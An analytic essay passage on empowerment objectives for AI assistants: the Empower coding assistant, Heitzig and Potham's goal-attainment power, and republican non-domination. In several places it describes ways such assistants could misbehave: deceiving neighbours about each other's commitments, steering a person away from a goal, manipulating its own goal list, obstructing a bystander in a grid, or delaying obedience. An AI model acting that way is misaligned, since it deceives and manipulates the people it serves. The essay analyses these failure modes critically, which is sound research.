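Suppose the next three tokens that a programmer wrote had probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.3. The improbability of the first is 0.07 bits, of the first two together 0.10 bits, and of all three 1.84 bits. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the method keeps only the first two. The assistant learns to write those two and stop, leaving the third to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues assume that the programmer would have accepted the continuation as a suggestion because the programmer wrote it, so the training needs no ratings.

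With simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32, which keeps a continuation only while the model assigns the whole of it a probability of at least 80%. For the study with real people, they chose 4 after a pilot, which lowers the required probability to about 6%. A fifty-fifty choice uses 1 bit of the threshold, so at this setting the assistant can learn from examples that run through three such choices. Ellis and colleagues describe an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more", which fits the stricter setting better than the one used with real people.

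The threshold also applies to the running total. Twenty tokens, each with a probability of 87%, add up to 4 bits, so the assistant may stop in the middle of a routine line, where there is little to decide.

### From predictable text to empowerment

The link to empowerment is the bound from the hiker's case, applied to the next token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

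The left side is effective empowerment with the discount set to zero, which keeps only the first term of the sum. Calculating the right side exactly would require the probability that this particular person would write each possible token. Ellis and colleagues use a language model's probabilities instead, and replace the average over everything the person might have written with the value for what they did write. They call the result a rough approximation.

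The bound works in only one direction. An unpredictable token might carry a lot of information or none, so stopping before it doesn't guarantee that the person's next action has much influence. But in the paper's formal model, the two sides of the bound are equal. The state is the whole text of the program, and people can only add to it. Until they finish, every later state contains the token they just typed, so there is no uncertainty about what it was. Any unpredictable token therefore counts as influence, including a word in a comment that nobody will read.

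The model that supplies the probabilities is given the code so far but not the problem the programmer is trying to solve, so its predictions reflect what programmers in general would write next. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version describes the training text as what the assistant is "confident every human would write".

### Simulated programmers and real ones

Ellis and colleagues generated the training text by having a language model, rather than people, attempt 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The same model then simulated the programmer. At each of up to 50 turns, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own. It worked on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every test.

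The rival assistants either received no extra training or were trained further on continuations of a fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best rival in each pairing.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
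| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, and also when the score penalised text the programmer had to read or write. This is good evidence that predictability is a better stopping rule than a fixed length. The size of the gain is less certain. In the fourth row, Empower's lead is about one standard error. The 2025 abstract reported an average gain of 192% over a trained rival, but only one pairing in the tables comes close, and the 2026 abstract omits the figure.

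Eighteen people then tried the method on one of two short Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Each person worked for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant used the method, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

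| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015, or about 0.03 in a two-sided test). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate, although they still rejected more than nine in ten. In total, they accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model. They deleted less text from Empower's suggestions, but those suggestions were only about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted a larger share of Empower's text (22% against 16%). Empower's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of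 people, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The people in the study may simply have liked being interrupted less. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports a similar pattern without an empowerment objective. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its assistant with a reward for suggestions that users accept and a penalty for those they reject. If the reward is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.25, showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when users have more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. To show that predictability made the difference with real people, a study would need a comparison assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at other places.

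A higher acceptance rate is also weak evidence of better help. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions, and that GitHub now also tracks how much accepted text stays in the program. In the simulations, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 59% of ten-token suggestions from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 49% of Empower's, but solved slightly more problems with Empower.

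The study did not measure autonomy. Its questionnaire asked people to rank the two assistants by relevance, by how often they had to delete the assistant's work and by how much they would enjoy using each, and it left space for notes. It did not ask whether they felt in charge of the program, understood the code they had accepted or would have made the same choices themselves. Their preference between the assistants can't answer these questions either, because *Who's in Charge?* reports that users of the assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

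Ellis and colleagues say their main limitation is that all their experiments used contest problems, which differ in style and difficulty from everyday code. This matters more for autonomy than they suggest, because a contest problem specifies exactly what the program must do. The programmer never has to decide what to build, who may use it or what it should do with people's data.

### The licence and the variable name

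According to the paper's abstract, an assistant should cede control "when there are important decisions to be made". Empower returns control to the person when the text becomes hard to predict. Letting the person make open decisions looks like respect for self-government, but only if the decisions that matter to people are the ones that are hard for a model to predict.

A programmer about to publish a project has to choose a licence. If nine out of ten similar projects use the MIT licence, which lets anyone build the code into a closed commercial product, then that name carries only log2(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, and even the strict assistant fills it in. But the programmer might have preferred the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Once others have copied the project under the MIT licence, the programmer can't easily withdraw that permission.

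A default privacy setting works the same way. If 85% of comparable apps send usage data to their makers unless the user objects, choosing that default carries 0.23 bits of information. The assistant fills it in, and the choice affects everyone who installs the app and never opens the settings.

Suppose the programmer needs a name for a running total and ten names are equally likely. The choice has 3.3 bits of entropy, so the strict assistant stops, although any of the ten would do. An exact calculation of effective empowerment would also give this choice a high score, because the name reappears throughout the rest of the program.

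No threshold lets the assistant complete variable names while leaving the choice of licence to the programmer. To stop at the licence, it needs a threshold of 0.15 bits or less, which also makes it stop at every variable name. With a threshold high enough to complete the names, it chooses the licence too. Choosing the licence is the more serious error, since a bad choice can last for years and an unnecessary stop takes only a few keystrokes.

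A defender of Empower can reply that the licence is only a suggestion, which the programmer can reject, and that nine in ten programmers would have chosen it anyway. Both points are reasonable as long as the programmer reads each short suggestion before accepting it, but approval can become a formality. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, concludes that final approval alone does not give users meaningful responsibility, because they may not understand the work well enough to judge it.

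Ellis and colleagues also expect the method to extend to agents that infer when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. The person would then not even need to press a key. A woman who writes to her brother every Sunday will almost certainly write this Sunday, but she would not want an assistant to send the letter for her.

It also matters why a choice is predictable. A programmer who has published under the GPL for twenty years is predictable because she chose that licence long ago, and an assistant that fills in the GPL follows her decision. In her case, completing predictable text supports self-government over time. But the model in Empower predicts from the text so far and from what programmers in general do, so it will suggest the MIT licence to her too unless something in the project shows her preference.

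### Do predictability and importance coincide?

Two invented cases can't show how often the two differ. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on the related question of whether the tokens a model gives a low probability are the ones programmers need to change. Thirty programmers corrected code written by Codex, an early code-writing model. Some of the code had highlights on the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, some had highlights on the tokens earlier participants had edited most often, and the rest had none.

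Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting. Programmers changed 26% of the improbable tokens and 19% of the others, so improbability was only a slight guide to what needed attention. With the highlights based on earlier edits, they changed 65% of the highlighted tokens and 13% of the others, and finished in 8.6 minutes on average instead of 9.6. In an example from the paper, the improbable token was a correct function name, while the error was a 1 that should have been −1, to which the model had given a high probability.

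This is only indirect evidence against treating predictability as importance, because a token that needs correcting isn't necessarily one that a programmer cares about deciding. Also, the people who predicted the edits had worked on the same three tasks, which gave them an unusual advantage.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* offers some evidence on the other side, finding that states and actions with high effective empowerment often mark pivotal moments. But it measures the AI agent's own influence, and the moments are pivotal for the agent's capabilities. They may have little to do with what a person wants to decide.

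A direct test would use real projects instead of contest problems. Before seeing any suggestions, programmers would mark the choices they wanted to make themselves, and researchers would then calculate how probable each choice was under the model. They would mainly look at how many marked choices fell below the threshold and how many of the assistant's stops came at choices nobody had marked. Some months later, they could also ask the programmers which accepted defaults they regretted. If nearly all the marked choices were hard to predict, Empower would be a good proxy for leaving important decisions to people, at least in programming.

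Other researchers use importance as the criterion. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which simulated users ask a model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and say that they will act on the answer. A model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. The average score across 25 models was 39.2%, ranging from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. Responses typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Language models wrote the test cases and graded the answers, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training towards the scores. Still, the test protects a decision that Empower might not, because it is easy to predict that someone who lists ten reasons for resigning will resign.

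Apart from the conference version, no work from 2026 seems to have tested Empower on people. Several new coding tools instead learn from programmers which decisions matter to them. *Aporia*, the assistant in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), asks the programmer for design decisions as the work proceeds, keeps them in a record that the programmer can edit, and ties each one to a specification of how the code should behave. *Hedwig* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts how often it checks in according to how the developer has responded before. The software around the model enforces some preferences as firm limits, which a programmer could use to forbid the agent from ever choosing a licence. These tools lack Empower's main attraction, which was that it needed neither questions nor feedback, and Ellis and colleagues are right that questions can interrupt people's work.

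People may also want to do some work themselves even when it is predictable and unimportant to the finished program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Someone learning to program might write a standard sorting function, which an assistant trained with Empower would complete because the code is highly predictable. Learning to write it would widen what the learner could do later, but with the discount at zero, the objective does not count that benefit.

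## Counting attainable goals instead of reachable states

Unlike empowerment and effective empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power represents what a person might want. It starts from a list of goals the person might have and scores a situation by how well they could attain each one, so the assistant still doesn't have to work out which goal the person actually has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is the most developed attempt to repair empowerment, because it derives the formula from stated requirements and then works out how an assistant using it would behave.

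### From a list of goals to a score

A goal, in this measure, is a set of states in which the person has what they want, such as all the states in which they are in the fifth room. For each goal on the list, the assistant estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. This takes a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their mistakes. The assistant then discounts for delay, so that a goal one step away counts for slightly less than a goal already attained. Call the resulting number, between 0 and 1, the goal's attainability, and write C₁, C₂ and so on for the goals on the list. Then

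goal-attainment power = log2 (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

where ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that the designer chooses.

In the hall with eight doors, a person can be sure of getting into whichever room they want. Ignoring the small discount, every attainability is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the sum is 8 and the score is log2 8 = 3 bits. In general, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals scores log2 k bits. This equals their empowerment if each goal corresponds to one outcome.

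Heitzig and Potham get the formula from seven axioms. Four of them make the score depend on a plain sum over goals:

- It makes no difference which goal has which attainability.
- Raising any attainability raises the score.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.

The fifth axiom concerns reliability. Moving some attainability from a harder goal to an easier one must increase power, so the function applied to each C has to curve upwards. Under the sixth, delaying every goal equally must never change how two situations rank, and only power functions such as C² meet both requirements. Under the seventh, the scores of two situations that don't affect each other must add up. Someone who can choose among eight rooms and, separately, between two lamps has sixteen combinations, and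 the base-2 logarithm turns 8 × 2 into 3 + 1.

The choice of ζ decides how much the score favours reliability. Suppose a person can pick either of two coin tosses, and the four possible results are four different goals. Each goal is then 50% attainable. With ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the person has 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If k outcomes occur at random whatever the person does, the score is then −log2 k, the mirror image of complete control. This is a tidy reason, but it has nothing to do with how people feel about risk. (Scores below zero arise only in one-step examples like this one. In general, Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which keeps power at zero or above.)

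They also prove that, with ζ = 1, goal-attainment power is never lower than empowerment when there is a single step, each outcome is a goal and the person always picks the best action. For the two buttons that light the correct lamp 90% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits, while goal-attainment power is log2(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85 bits, or 0.70 with ζ = 2. Empowerment is lower because it measures how much the lamps reveal about which button was pressed, whereas goal-attainment power depends only on how often the person can get the lamp they want.

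### Short menus, second thoughts and promises

Goal-attainment power can take human error into account, and this changes what an assistant does. Suppose it has to decide how many options to offer, each of which satisfies a different goal. The person usually picks the option they want, but more options mean more chances to pick a wrong one. In the standard model, the chance of picking the right one out of k is e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. The best number of options is then about

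(e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this comes to 19. The table shows the scores for menus of several lengths.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the one they want | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits | 3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 200 | 9% | 0.75 bits | 7.64 bits |

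An assistant that maximised empowerment would always offer more options, while this one stops at 19. But with 19 options, the person picks the wrong one nearly half the time. When ζ = 2, the best menu gives any fairly reliable chooser a success rate just above 50%, not only one with β = 3. A designer who thought this too low could raise ζ. At ζ = 10, the best menu has two options and the person succeeds about 95% of the time.

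The formula is much less favorable to people who choose unreliably. Because 2 × 0.71² is about 1, a single option scores higher than a choice between two if someone picks the right one less than about 71% of the time. An assistant following the score would stop offering this person choices. Someone with early dementia might choose that badly on some days and still care very much who decides what they have for lunch.

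Confirmation works in a similar way. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and says the wrong thing 10% of the time. The assistant can commit to acting only after a certain number of confirmations, with the exchange starting again if an answer contradicts the order. If it obeys at once, the person gets what they want 90% of the time. With one confirmation, the person gives two right answers 81% of the time and two wrong ones 1% of the time, so the right result eventually follows in 81 of 82 cases, or about 98.8%. A second confirmation would raise this to 99.9%. But each exchange takes time, and with a discount of 0.99 a step, attainability is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the assistant asks for one. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable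 Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), reported two confirmations for the same figures, but the later proof and the numbers here give one.

This works better for the man who wants to burn his diaries than the penalties for lost options do. His answer now decides whether the diaries are burned, because an assistant that never obeyed would make his goal unattainable.

However, the result assumes an assistant that values only the person's present power. An assistant that also values their later power has a second reason to ask, since the person keeps the choice until the assistant acts. The strength of this reason depends on how power is added up over time. In the simplest form of Heitzig and Potham's method, each step adds a penalty of 1 divided by the sum inside the logarithm, and the assistant tries to keep the discounted total low. The penalty is 1/6 when the person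 has six goals they are certain to attain, and 1 when they have only one.

Suppose a person who never makes mistakes wants one of six irreversible things done, and the assistant can commit in advance to waiting any number of steps before acting. Once it acts, the person has a single attained goal, which adds a penalty of 1 at every later step. If the person and the assistant both discount by 0.99 per step, the total penalty is lowest when the assistant waits about 70 steps. Heitzig and Potham are right that the assistant will eventually obey, but it could take a long time to do so.

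The costs also add up across people, which protects those with the fewest attainable goals. If one person falls from two goals they are certain to attain to one, the cost rises by 1/2, and no gain to another person with two such goals can offset that. Assistants that raised only one person's empowerment did not protect bystanders this way.

An assistant using the score would also make promises. Heitzig and Potham consider a perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it has not ruled out. They prove that the assistant never lowers its score by committing to what it would have done anyway, and usually raises it, because the person can then plan around the commitment. If the assistant has only a few buttons to label, it would ideally sort the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and give each button the behaviour that best serves its group. The promises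 support self-government over time, since plans, as Bratman understands them, depend on knowing what other people and things will do. The grouping works less well for someone whose goal fits none of the groups.

Trying to increase what people can attain could also lead the assistant to deceive them. Neighbours might all help to clear a blocked drain if each believed that the others would, so an assistant could raise everyone's attainability by falsely telling each neighbour that the rest had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham list this as a possible consequence and suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts. Without such a penalty, the score can rise through manipulation, which the condition of independence rules out.

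Nearly all of these results are proofs or calculations about very small models. The 2025 version reports an experiment in a grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The assistant treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Attaining one goal did not rule out any other, as in Du and colleagues' grids. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to break the approach.

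### The earlier cases again

Goal-attainment power does best in the cases where empowerment did not account for what a person was trying to do. It gives the assistant a reason to correct the swapped buttons and to unlock the doors beside the useless switches, provided the goals are to reach the rooms and no goal involves a switch.

Counting attainable goals solves most of the problems that effective empowerment had with settled wills. The hiker who always takes the left path could reach the other village if she wanted to, so she has 1 bit, and an assistant can't raise her score by making her less sure of her preference. The unwilling addict's score rises as he recovers. He can always take the drug, so that goal adds 1 to the sum. If he would succeed in abstaining on 5% of the evenings he tried, the sum is 1 + 0.05² and he has almost 0 bits. At 95% he has 0.93 bits, and when he can stop for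 good he has 1 bit, whereas effective empowerment fell back to zero at that point.

In other cases, the score depends on how the modeller lists the goals. The prisoner who must choose between blindness, exile and prison has 1.58 bits if these are three goals, the same as the graduate with three careers. If the modeller enters them as a single goal, "punished in some way", the prisoner has 0 bits. The modeller can't leave the punishments out, because every state has to satisfy some goal. The eight hiding places on Raz's island likewise score 3 bits as eight goals and 0 bits as one goal of staying hidden. The formula gives no reason to prefer either list. The axiom that swapping attainabilities between goals leaves the score unchanged plays much the same role as Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom, and Sen's objection applies to both.

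Heitzig and Potham warn that a separate list of goals might divide some goals into far more versions than others, through error or manipulation. They suggest making every possible future a goal instead. This removes the modeller's discretion over the list, but it brings back the problem of the useless switches. Counting histories of up to three steps, the free switches allow 585 futures and the unlocked doors 28, so the assistant would lock the doors again, scoring 9.2 bits instead of 4.8. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that an assistant maximising this kind of score can manipulate the choice of its own list.

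The lunar lander shows a problem that no list of goals can fix. Suppose the pilot can reach six positions in the air or land, all seven are goals, and the pilot is equally likely to want any of them at each step. If the copilot blocks the landing, the penalty is 1/6 per step. If it leaves the landing open, the penalty is only 1/7 per step in the air, but the pilot will eventually land, and the penalty is then 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 16.7 for blocking the landing and 94.3 for leaving it open. The copilot would leave it open only if the discount factor were below 1/6. Removing the positions in the air from the list stops the copilot from blocking the landing, because only landings would be left as goals. But if the list then contains six landing sites, the pilot is like the person with six irreversible requests, and may have to hover for about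 70 steps.

Counting attainable goals discourages commitments more than empowerment does. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer the woman with eight ordinary options a binding vow as a ninth if she had less than a 5.7% chance of taking it. With penalties of this kind the limit is about 1.6%, because they penalise states with few attainable goals so heavily. An assistant that thinks she is equally likely to have any of the nine goals puts the chance at 11% and withholds the vow. Heitzig and Potham expect similar behaviour where people could harm themselves, with the assistant providing the means only if it thinks they will most probably not use them. Many people would welcome this caution about a dangerous drug, but the formula treats the convent the same way. The assistant would also resist helping a couple have a child, because parenthood adds one attained goal but removes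 twelve holiday destinations.

The score also doesn't depend on how people came to have their goals or what they think of those goals. The monk and the prisoner could attain the same things tonight, so they get the same score. The willing and unwilling addicts also get the same score if their cravings are equally strong. The dean's brainwashers don't change Beth's score, because she could still spend an evening with friends if she decided to.

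### What people have reason to value

Heitzig and Potham say that Sen's capability approach inspired their measure. The approach assesses how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes a capability as real access to valuable "beings and doings", such as being in good health and having loving relationships. Sen calls what someone has actually achieved a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves may have the same functioning, since both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to be well fed.

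The measure captures half of this idea well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, whether a person can turn resources into a functioning depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which supporters of the approach call conversion factors. A library card does little for someone who can't read. Empowerment may count every book the card lets her borrow, but attainability would be low for any goal that required reading, so an assistant would have a reason to teach her to read.

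The measure omits the other half of Sen's approach, which concerns the kinds of lives that people have reason to value. The prisoner does not have reason to value a life of blindness merely because he can be sure of getting it. Martha Nussbaum, who developed a version of the approach with a list of central capabilities, calls it "evaluative and ethical from the start" (quoted in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, 2025). Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid such judgements. They think that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult and would require an AI system to have a deep understanding of meaning, and they want the measure to rest mostly on the structure of the world.

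They have a point, since few people would want a household robot to judge which of their goals are worth having. Sen refuses to draw up a list in advance and relies on reflective scrutiny by the people concerned. Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that even this procedure can't avoid assumptions about what is good. If that is right, goal-attainment power can't avoid them either, and they enter when someone writes the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about human goals, which would probably leave out most useless switches. But such a list would follow common opinion and serve people with unusual aims badly, as Sugden feared of any fixed list of options.

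In economics, *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (2025) also proposes a compromise, between measures that reward the variety of a person's options and measures that reward how much the person would value them. Measuring how much a person would value their options requires some information about that person's own values, as does the extension that Heitzig and Potham propose.

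### Learning which goals matter

Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their measure with goal inference. The model they have in mind is the assistance game, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also uses and in which only the person knows the goal at the start. Each goal gets a weight w equal to its current probability, and the score becomes

log2 (N × (w₁C₁^ζ + w₂C₂^ζ + …)),

where N is the number of goals, so that equal weights give back the original score. By changing how fast the assistant learns and forgets, a designer could choose any point between an assistant that only empowers and one that only pursues the goal it thinks most likely. They have not tested this.

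The weights would repair most of the cases that depended on the list. An assistant that has learned that the woman on the island hates being hunted gives the hiding places very little weight, however many there are, and builds the boat. The weights also help with the lander. A pilot on the ground scores in proportion to the probability that they wanted to land, and a pilot whose landing the copilot has blocked scores in proportion to the probability that they wanted something else. Once the copilot thinks it more likely than not that the pilot wants to land, blocking the landing no longer raises the score. The pilot's decision now affects the score, which it did not in any of the earlier objectives that rewarded options. A copilot that looks ahead could still gain by delaying the landing, because a pilot in the air who can still land has both possibilities, but the gain shrinks as the copilot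 becomes more certain of what the pilot wants.

Keeping some weight on unlikely goals also protects people when the assistant guesses their goals wrong. In the grid with heavy blocks, an assistant that put even a 1% weight on the person's true goal would have a reason to keep blocks off it, as long as doing so didn't make the likelier goals harder to reach.

But inferring goals brings back the risks that empowerment was meant to avoid. Suppose the assistant starts out treating the unwilling addict as equally likely to want the drug or want to abstain, and its model assumes that people act against their goal 10% of the time. After he takes the drug on two evenings, the assistant is 99% sure that he wants it. With a better model, in which an addict who wants to abstain fails on 95% of evenings, it is still 82% sure after he takes the drug every evening for a month. The assistant would then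 put most of its effort into making the drug easy to get.

He could tell the assistant that he wants to stop. But its designer would have to make it believe his words over his behaviour, and so decide that what people say they want to want counts for more than what they do. This is Frankfurt's view of the will, and it is controversial. People's words can also mislead, and asking them questions is usually the best remedy. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) examines cases where people misstate a goal because they have false beliefs about how the system works, and tests whether language models can detect the mismatch and ask questions that resolve it.

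Weights also give the assistant a reason to change what people want. Suppose Costella's Bob, the would-be doctor, has a 50% chance of attaining medicine and is certain to attain farming. The assistant gives medicine a weight of 0.9 and farming 0.1. With ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.325. If Bob comes to prefer farming and the weights swap, the sum rises to 0.925. Helping him get into medical school would raise it further if it succeeded, but persuading him may be much easier. An assistant that can foresee how its advice will change his goals, and that scores the future by the goals he will have then, therefore has a reason to talk him out of medicine. With equal weights it has no such reason, because his score would be the same whichever career he wanted.

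How fast an assistant forgets matters to people who have settled a question. Suppose an assistant is certain which of ten goals a person has, and each month it moves its weights a tenth of the way back towards equality. If the person gives no evidence of their goal for a year, its weight falls from 100% to about 35%, and the assistant starts to protect the alternatives again. A monk renews the evidence every morning by getting up to pray, but someone who decided years ago never to sell the family house gives no sign of it for years at a time. Slower forgetting would respect that decision, but it would also leave Parfit's nobleman with an assistant that still worked for his younger self long after he had changed his mind. A designer who sets the rate of forgetting therefore takes a side in the dispute over which of the two selves the nobleman's wife should obey.

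## A generous master: options that depend on someone else's will

Parfit's nobleman chose to give his wife power over his estates, but republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, is mainly concerned with power that the people under it cannot control. Its standard example, which Philip Pettit retells in an interview with Persuasion, is a slave with a kind master. Suppose the master lets the slave choose his work, marry and spend his evenings in town, and has never stopped him from doing anything. The master could still stop him at any moment, for any reason or none.

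Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A slave with a generous master can do as he likes only because the master is willing, so he has latitude but not liberty. The same applies to a worker whose employer could fire her for her political opinions but lets her voice them.

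The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that people who think freedom means being left alone have to accept some odd conclusions. On this view, a kind master's slaves are freer than a brutal master's, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay out of trouble. Republicans agree that these slaves are better off but deny that they are freer. They want the master to have less power, or the slaves to depend on him less, and a master's kindness changes neither.

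This version of the independence condition is demanding because the kind master violates the slave's independence without doing anything to him. Beth's dean, by contrast, violated hers by changing her values.

### The same 3 bits

Suppose two people each stand in a hall with eight doors. One holds the only keys to their doors, while in the other's hall an assistant controls the locks and leaves every door open. To calculate either person's empowerment, we must specify what everyone else will do, because the result of an action can depend on it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* therefore defines effective empowerment under a particular policy for the assistant, and goal-attainment power depends on that policy in the same way. If the policy is to leave every door open, each door leads to its room with certainty, so both people have 3 bits of empowerment.

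The slave who learns his master's moods also does well on these measures. Suppose he can ask for any of eight outings, and his master agrees if he asks after dinner and refuses if he asks in the morning. His empowerment is 3 bits from the start, because he could always have asked after dinner. Goal-attainment power takes into account that he doesn't know this. If he picks the time at random, he gets each outing half the time, so his score is log2(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit (with ζ = 2). Once he knows when to ask, it rises to 3 bits. An assistant guided by that score would raise it as much by teaching him when to ask as by getting him freed, if freedom brought him the same eight outings.

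Some philosophers would say that empowerment leaves nothing out here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter and others hold that non-domination is just an obscure name for security from interference, which empowerment does reflect. If the assistant locked all the doors on one day in a hundred, without warning, the person's score would fall to 2.97 bits. Pettit answers that someone under another's power has reason to be concerned about both the chance of interference and the power itself, which remains however small the chance. Even on Carter's view, assistants pose a practical difficulty, because the system that estimates the chance of interference is the one that might interfere.

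Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) reported in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that raising one person's empowerment can reduce another's, an effect that a single person's score leaves out. They were concerned with care, where an assistant may aim to improve someone's autonomy in general while relatives and carers share the same space. The longer paper that followed, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grids. An assistant moves boxes while two simulated people, a user and a bystander, walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once they reach them.

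The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. An assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. For an assistant trained to infer the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%, with the highest figure for assistants that could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In one layout, the empowerment assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it.

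The user's score doesn't reflect any of this. The program that estimates the score assumes that everyone else moves at random, so it gives a person in a given position the same score whatever the assistant is about to do. In a separate test with 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user earned less reward. But the sum of the two scores doesn't show that both people depend on what the assistant allows.

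### The worst the assistant could do

A measure could take the assistant's discretion into account by scoring the worst policy it could adopt instead of the one it follows:

worst-case empowerment = min over the assistant's policies of [max I(A; S′) under that policy].

In the second hall, the assistant's worst policy is to lock every door. The person then stays in the hall whatever they try, so they have 0 bits, while the person with the keys still has 3 bits. If the assistant hands over the keys to four doors, the worst it can do is lock the other four. The person can then enter any of four rooms or remain in the hall, so they have five outcomes, or 2.32 bits.

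An assistant that maximised this score would favour help it could not take back, such as teaching a woman to read instead of reading her letters to her. It would also have a reason to make binding promises, which Heitzig and Potham's assistant makes so that people can plan. In their model, a binding promise removes actions the assistant could otherwise take, so a promise to leave the doors open would raise the worst case from 0 bits to 3. A master could make his slave the same promise, but no court would hold him to it. To be binding, a promise has to rest on something the assistant does not control, such as a law or a lock it cannot operate.

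A problem with this measure is that nearly all dependence on help lowers the score. Suppose a man who can't get out of bed can only switch a lamp on or off, which gives him 1 bit. With a robot to lift him, he can reach any of eight rooms, which gives him 3 bits. If the worst the robot could do were to stop helping, his worst-case score would be 1 bit with or without it, so its help would add nothing to the score. But a robot strong enough to lift him out of bed is also strong enough to hold him out of reach of the lamp. His worst-case score with the robot is therefore 0 bits, and an assistant that maximised that score would leave. The same reasoning counts against relying on a surgeon, a bus driver or a physically stronger spouse.

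The philosopher Niko Kolodny brings a similar charge against republicanism. As Pettit reports it, Kolodny argues that any large enough group of people could join together and overpower you, so on the republican view everyone is always dominated. Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent that can interfere with you from one that might come to exist. Strangers who could form a gang don't dominate you until they have formed one and know what they can do. He adds that people need adequate protection, not absolute protection, and that they have enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The law can provide this, and sometimes so can social norms or the prospect of ostracism.

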